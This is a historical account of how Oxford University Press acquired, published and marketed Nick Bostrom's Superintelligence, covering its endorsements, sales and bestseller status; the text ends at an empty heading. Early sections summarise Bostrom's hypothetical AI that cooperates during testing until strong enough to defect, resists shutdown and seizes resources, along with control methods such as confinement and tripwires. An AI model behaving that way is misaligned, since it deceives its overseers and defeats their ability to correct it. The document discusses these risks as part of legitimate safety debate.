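# Oxford University Press and the publication of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

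## The book and how Oxford University Press came to publish it

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a book about what could happen if people built machines far cleverer than themselves. Its author, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a professor at the University of Oxford when the university's publishing house, Oxford University Press (OUP), published it in Britain on 3 July 2014. It became a bestseller despite having more than forty pages of endnotes, and it remains one of the best-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction.

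### The argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines the title term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that only plays chess doesn't meet the definition, however well it plays. Most of the book concerns machines, but Bostrom considers five routes to such an intellect: AI, copying a human brain into software, enhancing people biologically, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks between human minds.

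A machine as intelligent as a person might soon lead to one far more intelligent. Bostrom thinks the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, may have been the first to explain why. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thinks its speed would depend on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. If the explosion were very fast, the leading project might get so far ahead that no rival could stop it.

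Bostrom argues that this would be dangerous because almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Machines with very different goals would still have reasons to do some of the same things, such as preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. His best-known example, which he had used years before the book, is a machine given the job of raising a paperclip factory's output. It improves itself and eventually turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The machine has no malice towards anyone, and would resist being switched off only because it could no longer make paperclips. Good behaviour in testing would be little reassurance, since a weak system with bad goals would have good reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating.

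This leads to what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want. He sorts the possible solutions into two kinds. One limits what the machine can do, for instance by confining it or fitting tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble. The other shapes its motives, by giving it explicit rules or deliberately modest goals, or by having it work out what people would want if they had thought harder about it. He finds difficulties with all of these methods, and he expects people to get only one attempt, because a hostile superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it. The book opens with a fable about this problem, in which a flock of sparrows hoping for a strong servant sets off to find an owl egg before working out how to tame an owl.

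The book's tone is more cautious than this outline suggests. Bostrom calls the arrival of such machines within the century only "somewhat likely" and does not claim that a breakthrough is near. He writes in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," but adds that he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### The author and the manuscript

The 2014 title page lists Bostrom as a professor in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School, and as director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He founded FHI in 2005 to study very large questions about the human future. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, provided the money. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, the first grant could support a few people for three years.

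In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an online group who hoped that technology would abolish ageing and perhaps death, and he later helped to found the World Transhumanist Association. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Many of the ideas in *Superintelligence* had circulated in these circles for years. The journalist Raffi Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, thought the book's contribution was to apply the discipline of analytic philosophy to a disorderly body of thought from the edges of academia, though he did not find it deeply original. Bostrom told him that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that serious academics avoided it for fear of being associated with them.

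*Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a book about existential risk in general. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom started that book in 2009. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other subjects, but came to find many of these problems less compelling while the AI chapter kept growing, and eventually pasted that chapter into a new file. Ough dates the start of the general book to the early 2010s. Sandberg's date is better, partly because he was at FHI at the time and partly because other people had a draft by January 2011.

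The Future of Humanity Institute's first conference devoted to AI ran from 14 to 17 January 2011 at two Oxford colleges, St Catherine's and Jesus, according to the institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* page. Sandberg records that attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was one of the speakers. Bostrom was soon lecturing on the material. The Claremont McKenna College *Historical Archives* (2012) list a talk of his that February, "Superintelligence: The Machine Intelligence Revolution".

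Meanwhile an FHI study group on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad competence of a person, discussed the chapters as Bostrom wrote them, and its members produced papers from the same discussions. FHI hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, and held further conferences in December 2012 and September 2013. Bostrom developed the book as the institute turned towards AI, so the finished text drew on several years of argument among people who took the subject seriously. In his acknowledgements he describes the process as "fairly permeable" and thanks sixty people by name for discussions, including Hassabis, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

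### What OUP is and how it approves a book

OUP is a university press, which means that a university owns it and that it normally sends scholarly books to academic reviewers before accepting them. It is legally a department of the University of Oxford rather than a separate company, and the first lines of the copyright page of *Superintelligence* describe it as a department. According to Oxford University Press's *OUP and the University*, it has no shareholders and receives no subsidy from the university. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University Press* page reports that it has more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above £800 million a year, from schoolbooks, English-language courses, dictionaries, bibles and journals as well as scholarship.

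The Delegates of the Press, a group of senior Oxford academics, oversee Oxford University Press on the university's behalf. They authorise publications and meet every fortnight in term, with the Vice-Chancellor as chair.

A proposal reaches them late in the process. Under OUP's current procedure, an author first approaches one acquisitions editor, who makes an initial assessment and, if it is favourable, sends the proposal to outside experts. According to OUP's guide for authors, these reviewers also see any sample chapters and ordinarily know who the author is. They judge the likely contribution to the field, the author's expertise, the standard of the research and the value to the intended readers. For a scholarly monograph, OUP normally wants at least two reports, according to its statement on the *Oxford University Press* page of OAPEN, a library of open-access books. The editor removes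 the reviewers' names and passes the reports to the author, who has to respond to them. Bad reports can end the process or require the author to write a new proposal.

If the reports and the answer are good enough, the editor takes both to an internal publishing meeting, and from there they go to the Delegates. The editor can offer a contract only after the Delegates approve. The Delegates are therefore approving a proposal and its reviews, often before the book is finished. Their approval does not mean they agree with the book. Louise Richardson, then Vice-Chancellor, wrote in Oxford University Press's *Foreword by the Vice-Chancellor* (2022) that Delegates sometimes argue for publishing "a book with whose arguments they strongly disagree".

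It is less clear how this applies to trade books, which are priced and marketed for general readers and sold through ordinary bookshops. The current guide refers only to academic and professional titles, so the best evidence is historical. In *Trade Publishing*, a chapter on OUP's general list between 1970 and 2004, Angus Phillips explains that editors could once simply report trade books to the Delegates. After Andrew Malcolm sued OUP in 1986 for failing to publish his book, the Press became nervous about giving editors so much discretion. By the late 1980s it wanted less risk, and it decided that trade books should follow the academic procedure, with reports from outside advisers.

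The rule suited trade publishing badly. Literary agents sometimes wanted an answer within days, and the agony aunt Claire Rayner refused to submit to review, so OUP did not publish her. The separate trade department closed in 1999, but other parts of the Press continued to publish trade books. *Superintelligence* falls between trade and academic publishing. It has the notes and bibliography of a monograph, but Bostrom promises in the preface that non-technical readers can follow the main points without the mathematics. Being classed as a trade book probably would not have exempted it from outside review in 2013. This is an inference from a policy some 25 years older than the book, and it is hard to say how strictly OUP still applied it.

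### The deal with OUP

Bostrom's *CV* lists two earlier OUP books, both co-edited collections. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, gathered essays on dangers such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. FHI held a conference on the same theme that year, with AI as one of several topics. OUP reissued the volume in paperback in 2011, while Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*. *Human Enhancement* (2009), with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, collected essays by moral philosophers on the use of technology to improve human capacities, which had been FHI's main subject in its first years. Savulescu had told Bostrom, years before, that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford.

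By 2013 OUP had already published Bostrom's work on catastrophe and human enhancement, but in edited volumes with many contributors. A long argument by one author about machines taking control was a bigger commitment. Routledge had published his only earlier book as sole author, *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

OUP also had a list for the new book to join, including Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), on why physics struggles to describe the human mind. Dawkins had worried that a commercial publisher might sensationalise his book. Phillips quotes an internal memo from 1976 in which OUP's science editor, Michael Rodgers, said that the Oxford imprint could offer Dawkins something because it "would confer a stamp of respectability". Ivon Asquith, a former history editor at the Press, told Phillips in 2011 that OUP could suit a scholar who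 wanted a wider audience but distrusted the standards of commercial publishers. Bostrom, who had complained about cranks, fits that description well, but it is a guess that this was why he chose OUP.

*The Bookseller*, the British book trade magazine, reported the acquisition on 21 November 2013 under the headline "Superintelligent Swede snapped up by OUP". Keith Mansfield was the book's editor, though an older version of Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* entry lists him alongside OUP as publisher. In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks "my editor Keith Mansfield" for encouragement throughout the project and names him again among eleven people who gave especially detailed comments.

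Mansfield was well suited to the job. Quercus Books' undated biography, *Keith Mansfield*, describes a Cambridge-trained mathematical physicist who had spent more than twenty years in computing, technology and science publishing and had written three science fiction novels. He was working with FHI when it was written. This shows that he shared Bostrom's concerns by then, if not earlier, but it isn't evidence that the two had ties before the deal.

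The book was probably well advanced when the notice appeared. OUP published it a little over seven months later, which is quick for 352 pages with that many notes, and the hardback has a Library of Congress number from 2013. If OUP followed its usual order, the outside reports and the Delegates' approval came before the contract, and so before the notice. Mansfield's encouragement "throughout the project" also suggests an earlier start, although Bostrom does not say when the two began to work together.

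The public record does not show whether Bostrom approached OUP or OUP approached him. Either would have been ordinary. OUP found *The Selfish Gene* because one of its Delegates, who belonged to the same college as Dawkins, sent Rodgers a postcard about it. No one has disclosed what OUP paid for Bostrom's book. OUP was thrifty with popular science. Dawkins received a modest advance and Penrose none. The chemist Peter Atkins received a substantial one for a 2003 book, but it was still well below what a London trade house might have offered. It is also unknown whether other publishers bid for Bostrom's book. Trade magazines routinely describe acquisitions as "snapped up", so the phrase is not evidence of an auction.

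The most important gap concerns the reviewers, because a university press's claim to authority rests largely on them. OUP's present policy is to avoid reviewers from the author's own faculty and, where it can, recent colleagues. That would have been a useful safeguard for *Superintelligence*, because Bostrom was an Oxford professor, OUP was a department of the university, and Oxford academics had to approve the book. But OUP keeps its reviewers anonymous, and no reports on the book are public. The publicly named critics are Mansfield and ten others whom Bostrom thanks for detailed comments. At least three of the ten, Dewey, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, worked at FHI, and a fourth, Ćirković, had edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom.

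## Publication, endorsements and the bestseller list, 2014 to 2015

OUP published *Superintelligence* in Britain on 3 July 2014, and Bostrom lectured on it at the Royal Society of Arts in London that lunchtime. The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university that housed FHI, announced the book the same day. In the announcement, Bostrom called superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced".

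The American hardback came out two months later. ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gives the date as 1 September, but OUP's American branch gave 3 September when it offered the book to reviewers on NetGalley, a website for advance copies. The later date is the better one because it came from the publisher and because 1 September was a public holiday in the United States.

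Bostrom toured the United States as soon as the hardback was out. The Future of Humanity Institute listed seven talks between 3 and 12 September, including one at Microsoft's research laboratory, one at Google's headquarters and a sold-out evening at Seattle's Town Hall. A Harvard student group and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation concerned with existential risk, hosted him in Boston. He gave the last talk in Berkeley for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on the dangers of AI for years. The television network C-SPAN broadcast that talk on its books programme (MIRI, 2014), and MIRI started an online reading group for the book.

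Bostrom gave a public lecture at the Oxford Martin School on 13 October. A book signing and drinks followed, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Oxford Martin Lecture on Superintelligence* (2014). The school streamed the talk live and listed itself, the institute and a programme on the impacts of future technology as hosts. Bostrom directed both the institute and the programme.

OUP's own publicity is harder to trace. It supplied advance copies through NetGalley, and by mid-July some Amazon customers had received free hardbacks through a scheme for regular reviewers. But Bostrom's institute, his university and groups that already shared his concerns provided many of the platforms for promoting the book.

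### The academic endorsements

Three scientists endorsed the book for OUP. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that Bostrom makes a persuasive case that AI's future impact is "perhaps the most important issue the human race has ever faced". Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, thought that people inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction might change their minds after reading the book. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called Bostrom "one of the world's clearest thinkers". The Future of Humanity Institute reproduced all three statements on its website.

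The three endorsements probably date from before publication. A copy of Amazon's American page for Bostrom's hardback, archived on 11 September 2014, has them alongside extracts from two July reviews, but has nothing from Elon Musk, who had recommended the book more than five weeks earlier. The scientists' statements don't come from published reviews, so OUP most likely asked for them in advance, as publishers usually do.

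OUP later quoted a fourth academic, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who was not part of this group. His phrase "terribly important" comes from a review he wrote for the Swedish magazine *Axess* and translated for his blog in September (Haggstrom, 2014).

All three scientists already knew the subject. Bostrom thanks Russell in the book for discussions. Rees had written the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* and co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Bostrom was on the board. Tegmark had published a newspaper article on the dangers of AI that year with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others. They were still eminent scientists with reputations to lose. None of them wrote that disaster was likely, but Russell and Tegmark clearly agreed with Bostrom that the problem was enormous. Rees only called the book original and well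 argued.

### The newspaper reviews

The first major reviews came out in July. Clive Cookson, science editor of the *Financial Times*, wrote on 13 July that there was "no doubting the force" of Bostrom's arguments, and that the problem deserved the next generation's best mathematicians. He also found some of the language opaque and blamed Bostrom's training as a philosopher. According to MIRI, the newspaper put the book at the top of its summer science reading list.

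Caspar Henderson was less enthusiastic in *The Guardian* on 17 July, where he reviewed *Superintelligence* with a book by the scientist James Lovelock. Henderson pointed out that even the best existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that people had been wrongly expecting AI to overtake them since the 1960s. He noted that some of Bostrom's colleagues thought nuclear war was a greater threat, but he still concluded that it would be unwise to rule out the possibility of AI overtaking humans.

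*The Economist* reviewed the book on 9 August. Its reviewer complained that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on speculation built upon "plausible conjecture", and thought the arrival of a second intelligent species seemed remote. The reviewer still called the book valuable, because the consequences of such an arrival would be so large. The next day Tom Chivers wrote in *The Telegraph* that the book was hard to read but worth the effort.

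The Amazon page for Bostrom's book quotes Brian Clegg's review selectively. It includes his description of the book as "a magnificent conception" but leaves out his warning that it "isn't really a popular science book". Clegg, who gave the book three stars on his popular science website, thought the first handful of chapters would suit everyone but most of the rest read like a textbook for students of philosophy or AI. He did admire the ideas, and thought that philosophy students and AI developers should have to read them.

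Reviewers mainly questioned how readable the book was and how soon such machines might arrive. They objected less often to the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous if someone built one. That was a good reception for a subject that Bostrom himself associated with cranks, and half of the reviews appeared before any celebrity had mentioned the book publicly.

### Musk, Gates and Altman

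Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014. He wrote that it was "worth reading" and that people had to be "super careful with AI", which he thought could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes in full a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts up a computer's main system.

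The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that Twitter users shared or favourited Musk's recommendation thousands of times. News organisations in Britain and America covered it within days. Most of the tweet is about AI, and its only praise for the book is "worth reading". Musk's second tweet goes further than Bostrom, who had avoided claiming that a breakthrough was near.

It is not known exactly how Musk came to read *Superintelligence*, but he didn't find it by chance. Bostrom or OUP may have sent him a copy, or he may have bought one, since the e-book was already on sale in America. Bostrom names him in the acknowledgements, so the two had discussed the subject before the book went to press. Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build software with human-level vision, language and movement, and he began to voice his worries publicly after that, according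 to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*. He recommended another book on the same danger, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. Musk was already worried about AI when he recommended *Superintelligence*, so his tweet is poor evidence that Bostrom had changed Musk's mind.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", in an answer that Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives in full. He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which could be good if people managed it well, and to become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with "Elon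 Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. This first comment from Gates didn't mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence*, so it supported the concern without endorsing the book. Days earlier, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research, had played down the danger, as The Week's *Bill Gates* noted.

In a blog post in February 2015, Sam Altman called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, a line that Ough quotes. Altman was 29 and had recently taken over Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains start-ups. He would co-found OpenAI with Musk that December. In the post he made his own argument that superhuman machines could threaten humanity's survival, and he mentioned Bostrom's book as further reading.

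Gates recommended the book on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Liu (2015) reported that day, in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, that Gates and Musk were guests at a breakfast session hosted by Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is hard, and wanted far more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. Gates replied that he saw the risk the same way and would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015).

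This time Gates gave reasons, which 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes at length.

Gates argued that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on a slow computer with little memory, and every new human has to start learning from nothing. Once programmers put such an algorithm into silicon, he said, the machine would pass the human level almost at once, and it could read everything on the internet. He asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" His argument is close to Bostrom's case for a fast intelligence explosion, so Gates was accepting a central part of the book's argument as well as recommending the book.

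In March 2016, Gates said again on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and Hawking (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). That June, at the Code Conference in California, he recommended *Superintelligence* again, together with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. He sounded less worried in his remark that "there's no threat", which the headline of *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'* (Mollman, 2023) contrasts with Musk's view.

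### The "New York Times bestseller"

Khatchadourian calls *Superintelligence* a "*Times* best-seller", and OUP uses the same description for the paperback. Bostrom calls it a "surprise" *Times* best-seller on the website for his later book *Deep Utopia*. None of them says which list it was on. The documented listing is 17th place on the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014, published on 8 September.

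The science list is much easier to reach than the main nonfiction list, which is the one most people think of. The main list covers every subject and comes out weekly. The edition in The New York Times (2014) of 14 September, for example, ranked sales for the week ending 30 August. The newspaper's lists for particular subjects were monthly, as the *New York Times Business Best Sellers for August 2014* (2014) also show. Bostrom had to outsell other science books to reach the science list, while on the main list he would have competed with Malcolm Gladwell, Thomas Piketty and celebrity memoirs.

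There is no sign that Superintelligence reached the main New York Times list. It is missing from the lowest places on the six weekly lists dated 24 August to 28 September, where it would most plausibly have appeared. A higher place is very unlikely in August, when sixteen science books were outselling it. September is less certain because the American hardback had just come out. But the archived Amazon page ranks it 1,284th among all books eight days after publication, in the middle of the tour. In the week to 14 September, a book needed to sell 3,260 print copies to come 25th in American hardback nonfiction, according to Publishers Weekly (2014). Amazon's ranking changes constantly and cannot be converted exactly into sales, but a book ranked 1,284th seems unlikely to have been selling at that pace. Superintelligence may have made another monthly science list later.

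The e-book explains how the book was ranked in August, before its official American publication date in September. eReaderIQ, a website that tracks Kindle prices, dates the Amazon.com edition to 2 July and recorded a price of $19.99 on 18 July. MIRI told its supporters on 1 August that Americans could already buy the Kindle version, and a verified Kindle buyer reviewed it on Amazon's American site on 25 August. The monthly lists also seem to have included e-books, since an edition of John Brooks's *Business Adventures* from Open Road, a publisher known mainly for e-books, was third on the August business list. Some shops may also have sold the hardback early, but the ranking does not depend on that.

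Musk's tweet may have made the book a bestseller. He posted it on 3 August, and the only documented listing covers August. The tweet also brought the book to American television news a month before the hardback was available in the United States. A low place on a specialist list probably didn't require huge sales, so a recommendation shared by thousands of people could well have been enough.

Musk's tweet was probably the largest single cause of the book's August bestseller listing, though the evidence is only circumstantial. The *Economist* and *Telegraph* reviews also appeared in August, and the *Financial Times* had already praised the book. Sales figures for the weeks before and after the tweet would settle much of the question, as would a ranking for July, when the e-book was on sale but Musk had not yet tweeted about it, but neither is public. Altman and Gates can't have contributed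 to the listing, because they did not praise the book until 2015.

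## The 2016 paperback, the translations and the sales

When OUP prepared the paperback of *Superintelligence*, it could advertise the book's bestseller listing and two famous admirers. An online bookshop lists the British publication date as 14 April 2016. OUP's websites give 29 March for Australia, where it cost A$32.95, and 14 July for India.

The paperback cost £9.99 or $15.95, according to Wilson's (2017) review in the journal *Information Research*. This was a little over half the price of the hardback, which had cost £18.99 or $29.95.

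The paperback was also longer, at 432 pages against the hardback's 352, but its pages are about a third smaller. With the same type and margins, the original text alone would have needed more than 500 pages of that size, so OUP must have set it more tightly. The 80 extra pages therefore can't be used to estimate the length of the new afterword.

### How OUP sold the paperback

OUP's Indian page for Bostrom's paperback lists "New York Times bestseller" as the first selling point. OUP then advertises "original material based on new research" and assures general readers that the book explains its terminology. The press was still selling the book as both scholarship and a trade book.

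The endorsements changed more. In September 2014, the Amazon page for the hardback quoted scientists and reviewers. On the Indian page for the paperback, Bill Gates comes first, with "I highly recommend this book", followed by Stuart Russell and the other scientists. Elon Musk is near the bottom. In January 2026, the bookshop's listing started with Musk, Gates and the election forecaster Nate Silver, then Russell. The bookshop seems to have copied its text from OUP's trade data. If so, OUP came to think that famous readers would sell the book better than professors, though the listings don't show whose endorsements persuaded people to buy it.

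At the top of that listing, Musk's tweet is cut to "Worth reading." A longer version further down includes his warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so OUP wasn't hiding it. The Future of Humanity Institute used a version in between, which keeps his call to be "super careful with AI" but omits the comparison with nuclear weapons. The shortest version is faint praise, probably printed only because it came from Musk.

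Bostrom had his own reasons to be wary of the comparison. In Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Bostrom said that nuclear technology is fairly simple to control and that the main danger is deliberate use. With superintelligence, he worried more that people would be unable to make the machine do what they intended. He also feared that AI developers might deny the risks altogether if they felt vilified. There is no evidence that either concern led to the shorter quotation.

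The Indian page also carries an endorsement from Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford University, who wrote that "every intelligent person should read it". In the book's first chapter, Bostrom quotes Nilsson's complaint that a concern for "respectability" had made AI researchers timid. OUP also printed "A damn hard read", from the *Sunday Telegraph*. This probably comes from Tom Chivers's review, which went on to recommend the book.

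### The afterword and what had happened since 2014

OUP describes the afterword only as covering "recent developments in the field". Bostrom added it after the fifteen existing chapters and left old forecasts in those chapters. The clearest example is in the first chapter of the paperback, where Bostrom rates the best Go software of 2012 as a very strong amateur in a table of game-playing programs. He writes that if such programs kept improving at the same rate, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

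The typesetter's stamp on these pages is dated 2 February 2016. Six days earlier, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. When the paperback reached British shops a month later, its forecast was already out of date. Wilson thought AlphaGo had succeeded through genuine AI, or at least machine learning, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue had relied on huge computing power.

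This mistake does little harm to the book's argument. Bostrom forecast what would happen if a trend continued, and progress outpaced it. If anything, the mistake suggests he was too cautious about the pace of AI.

In the 2016 paperback, Bostrom also kept the surveys of experts on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He still thought these figures gave too little weight to later dates, and that a 10% chance of such machines not existing by 2075, or even 2100, was too low.

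OUP's websites list some chapters under different titles from the hardback's. "The kinetics of an intelligence explosion" appears as "Singularity Dynamics", and "Crunch time" as "Nut-Cutting Time". These are probably titles from an early draft that OUP never corrected in its catalogue, rather than further revisions by Bostrom. He explains in the first chapter that he avoids the word "singularity" because it has too many meanings.

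The largest change between the two editions was that more people took the subject seriously. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The attendees included Bostrom, Musk, Russell and Demis Hassabis. On its *Nick Bostrom* page, FLI treats the meeting as a forerunner of its later conferences on beneficial AI.

An open letter followed, calling for research into making AI systems reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. Thousands of people eventually signed it, including many AI researchers. The letter was much milder than *Superintelligence*. The research agenda published with it covered unemployment, the law on self-driving cars and the control of very advanced systems, so people could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument about extinction.

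Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on AI safety. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of it from Musk's donation and some from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI policy. The paperback's title page therefore adds "Director, Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre" to the posts Bostrom had held in 2014. Buyers could not have learned from Musk's endorsement that he was by then also funding Bostrom's work.

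FLI and Musk already shared Bostrom's concerns in 2014, so not all of this resulted from the book.

Bostrom gave his own view of the change in the interview with Fitch, which probably dates from 2016 or 2017, since Fitch mentions Robin Hanson's book on brain emulation as new. He said he had written *Superintelligence* to draw attention to the risk, to break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. He considered the first aim achieved. On the second, he said a technical research agenda had emerged in the previous couple of years and now needed very good people to work on it. He no longer thought the subject needed more alarm. He saw the challenge as directing the attention somewhere useful and bringing AI developers and safety researchers into one community.

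### The foreign editions

OUP sold foreign publishers licences to translate the book and sell it in their own languages. Oxford University Press' *Trade Books July–December 2016* (2016), a catalogue for booksellers, shows that five members of staff divided this work by language. One handled Chinese and Korean, another French and Japanese, and a third Dutch, Greek, Italian and Russian. A fourth handled German, Turkish and the languages of Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and the fifth handled Spanish, Portuguese, the Nordic languages and those of South East Asia.

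The German edition, Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* (2014), was one of the first translations. Suhrkamp, a Berlin publisher known for literature and philosophy, published it in Jan-Erik Strasser's translation. The book is more than 470 pages long and would have taken months to translate, so Suhrkamp probably bought the rights before Musk's tweet in August. If so, at least one major foreign publisher wanted the book without a celebrity endorsement.

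CITIC Press published a Chinese edition in 2015. A Russian edition from Mann, Ivanov and Ferber and a Spanish edition from Teell followed in 2016. Dunod published the book in French in 2017. That November, the book-publishing arm of the Japanese business newspaper group Nikkei released a 717-page Japanese edition, *スーパーインテリジェンス* (*Superintelligence*). The publisher promoted it as a book the whole world was talking about, finally available in Japanese.

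All six publishers are commercial companies rather than university presses, and they put their own names on the book. The German edition mentions OUP on the copyright page. Some of the six do have academic ties. Dunod publishes many textbooks, and Suhrkamp issued a "special academic edition" in 2016 that had reached its fourth printing by 2020.

The University of Oxford was more visible than OUP in the translations. Suhrkamp's and Nikkei's notes on the author both introduce Bostrom as a professor at the university, so foreign readers probably learned of the Oxford connection more through his job than through his publisher. The book spread widely in translations that barely displayed the OUP imprint, which makes them a useful check on how much the imprint mattered.

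The foreign editions also differ in content. Suhrkamp's table of contents lists no afterword, even in the 2020 printing, so German readers were still buying the 2014 version of the book.

### How many copies and how many people

Bostrom says in the preface that he wrote the book for an earlier version of himself, and jokes that this could be a rather small readership. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* gives the best available sales figure, over 250,000 copies worldwide, and reports translations into 31 languages.

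That document is an impact case study. Every few years British universities submit their research to a national assessment that guides public funding. In the 2021 round, a quarter of the overall result depended on the effects of research outside academia, which universities described in short case studies and panels judged on "reach and significance". Oxford's philosophers submitted this one to show what Bostrom and his colleagues had achieved between 2014 and the end of 2020. They had a reason to make those achievements look large, and the document should be read with that in mind. It even mentions an author, Jude Mace, who became interested in superintelligence after reading the book and later wrote a book of her own.

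The sales figure is still believable. Oxford employed the author and owned the publisher, so it was well placed to get the number. But none of the case study's eleven supporting sources is a royalty statement or a letter from OUP. Oxford also does not say whether the total includes e-books, audiobooks and the foreign editions. If it includes Suhrkamp's and CITIC's sales, OUP itself sold a good deal fewer than 250,000 copies.

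Sales of 250,000 copies over the six and a half years from publication to the end of 2020 average about 740 a week worldwide. In September 2014, a book needed more than four times that many weekly print sales to rank 25th in American hardback nonfiction. *Superintelligence* was a steady seller rather than a blockbuster, but even that is remarkable for a book its own publisher advertised as a damn hard read.

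The claim about the book's audience is much weaker. In the summary, the University of Oxford writes that the book had reached over 7,000,000 people online through various media. Later in the same document, it shortens this to "Superintelligence has reached over 7,000,000 people". The number seems to come from Bostrom's March 2015 talk at TED, an organisation that puts short lectures online. By October 2020 the talk had more than 4.8 million views on TED's website and 2.2 million on YouTube, which together make 7 million.

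The number of people who watched the talk must be lower than the total number of views, perhaps much lower, because someone who watched it three times could add three to the total, and someone who watched it on both sites would appear in both counts. A person who gave up after a minute may also count as much as one who watched to the end.

People who watched the talk, which lasts under seventeen minutes and presents some of the same ideas, did not necessarily read the book either. Even the sales figure is only a rough guide to readership, because some buyers never finish a book and some copies have many readers. But Oxford's figure of 7 million leaves out everyone who came across Bostrom's argument in *The New Yorker*, on the BBC's *Hardtalk* or in the coverage of Musk's tweet, so the total audience for his ideas could well have been larger.

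There is no public sales figure for the years since 2020. The total must have grown, and the surge of interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably helped. OUP has not replaced the 2016 text with a second edition, so new copies presumably still contain the prediction that computers might beat the world's best Go player in about a decade. The paperback was still in stock at the British online bookshop in January 2026, with a list price of £11.99, and OUP's Australian site still listed it that July.

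## What the university-press name did for arguments about AI risk, 2014 to 2026

Before *Superintelligence*, the people most worried about machines taking over mostly wrote on mailing lists and blogs or worked for small non-profits such as MIRI. Ough notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and whose ideas Bostrom draws on, had quit high school to teach himself. Bostrom had complained to Khatchadourian about this reputation for crankiness.

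A university press could help with that problem in several ways. Readers can assume that outside experts looked at the book before publication. Journal editors and librarians may pay it more attention. An academic or official who wants to raise a strange-sounding subject can cite a book from Oxford instead of a blog post. These effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for any of them.

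### Academic and official readers

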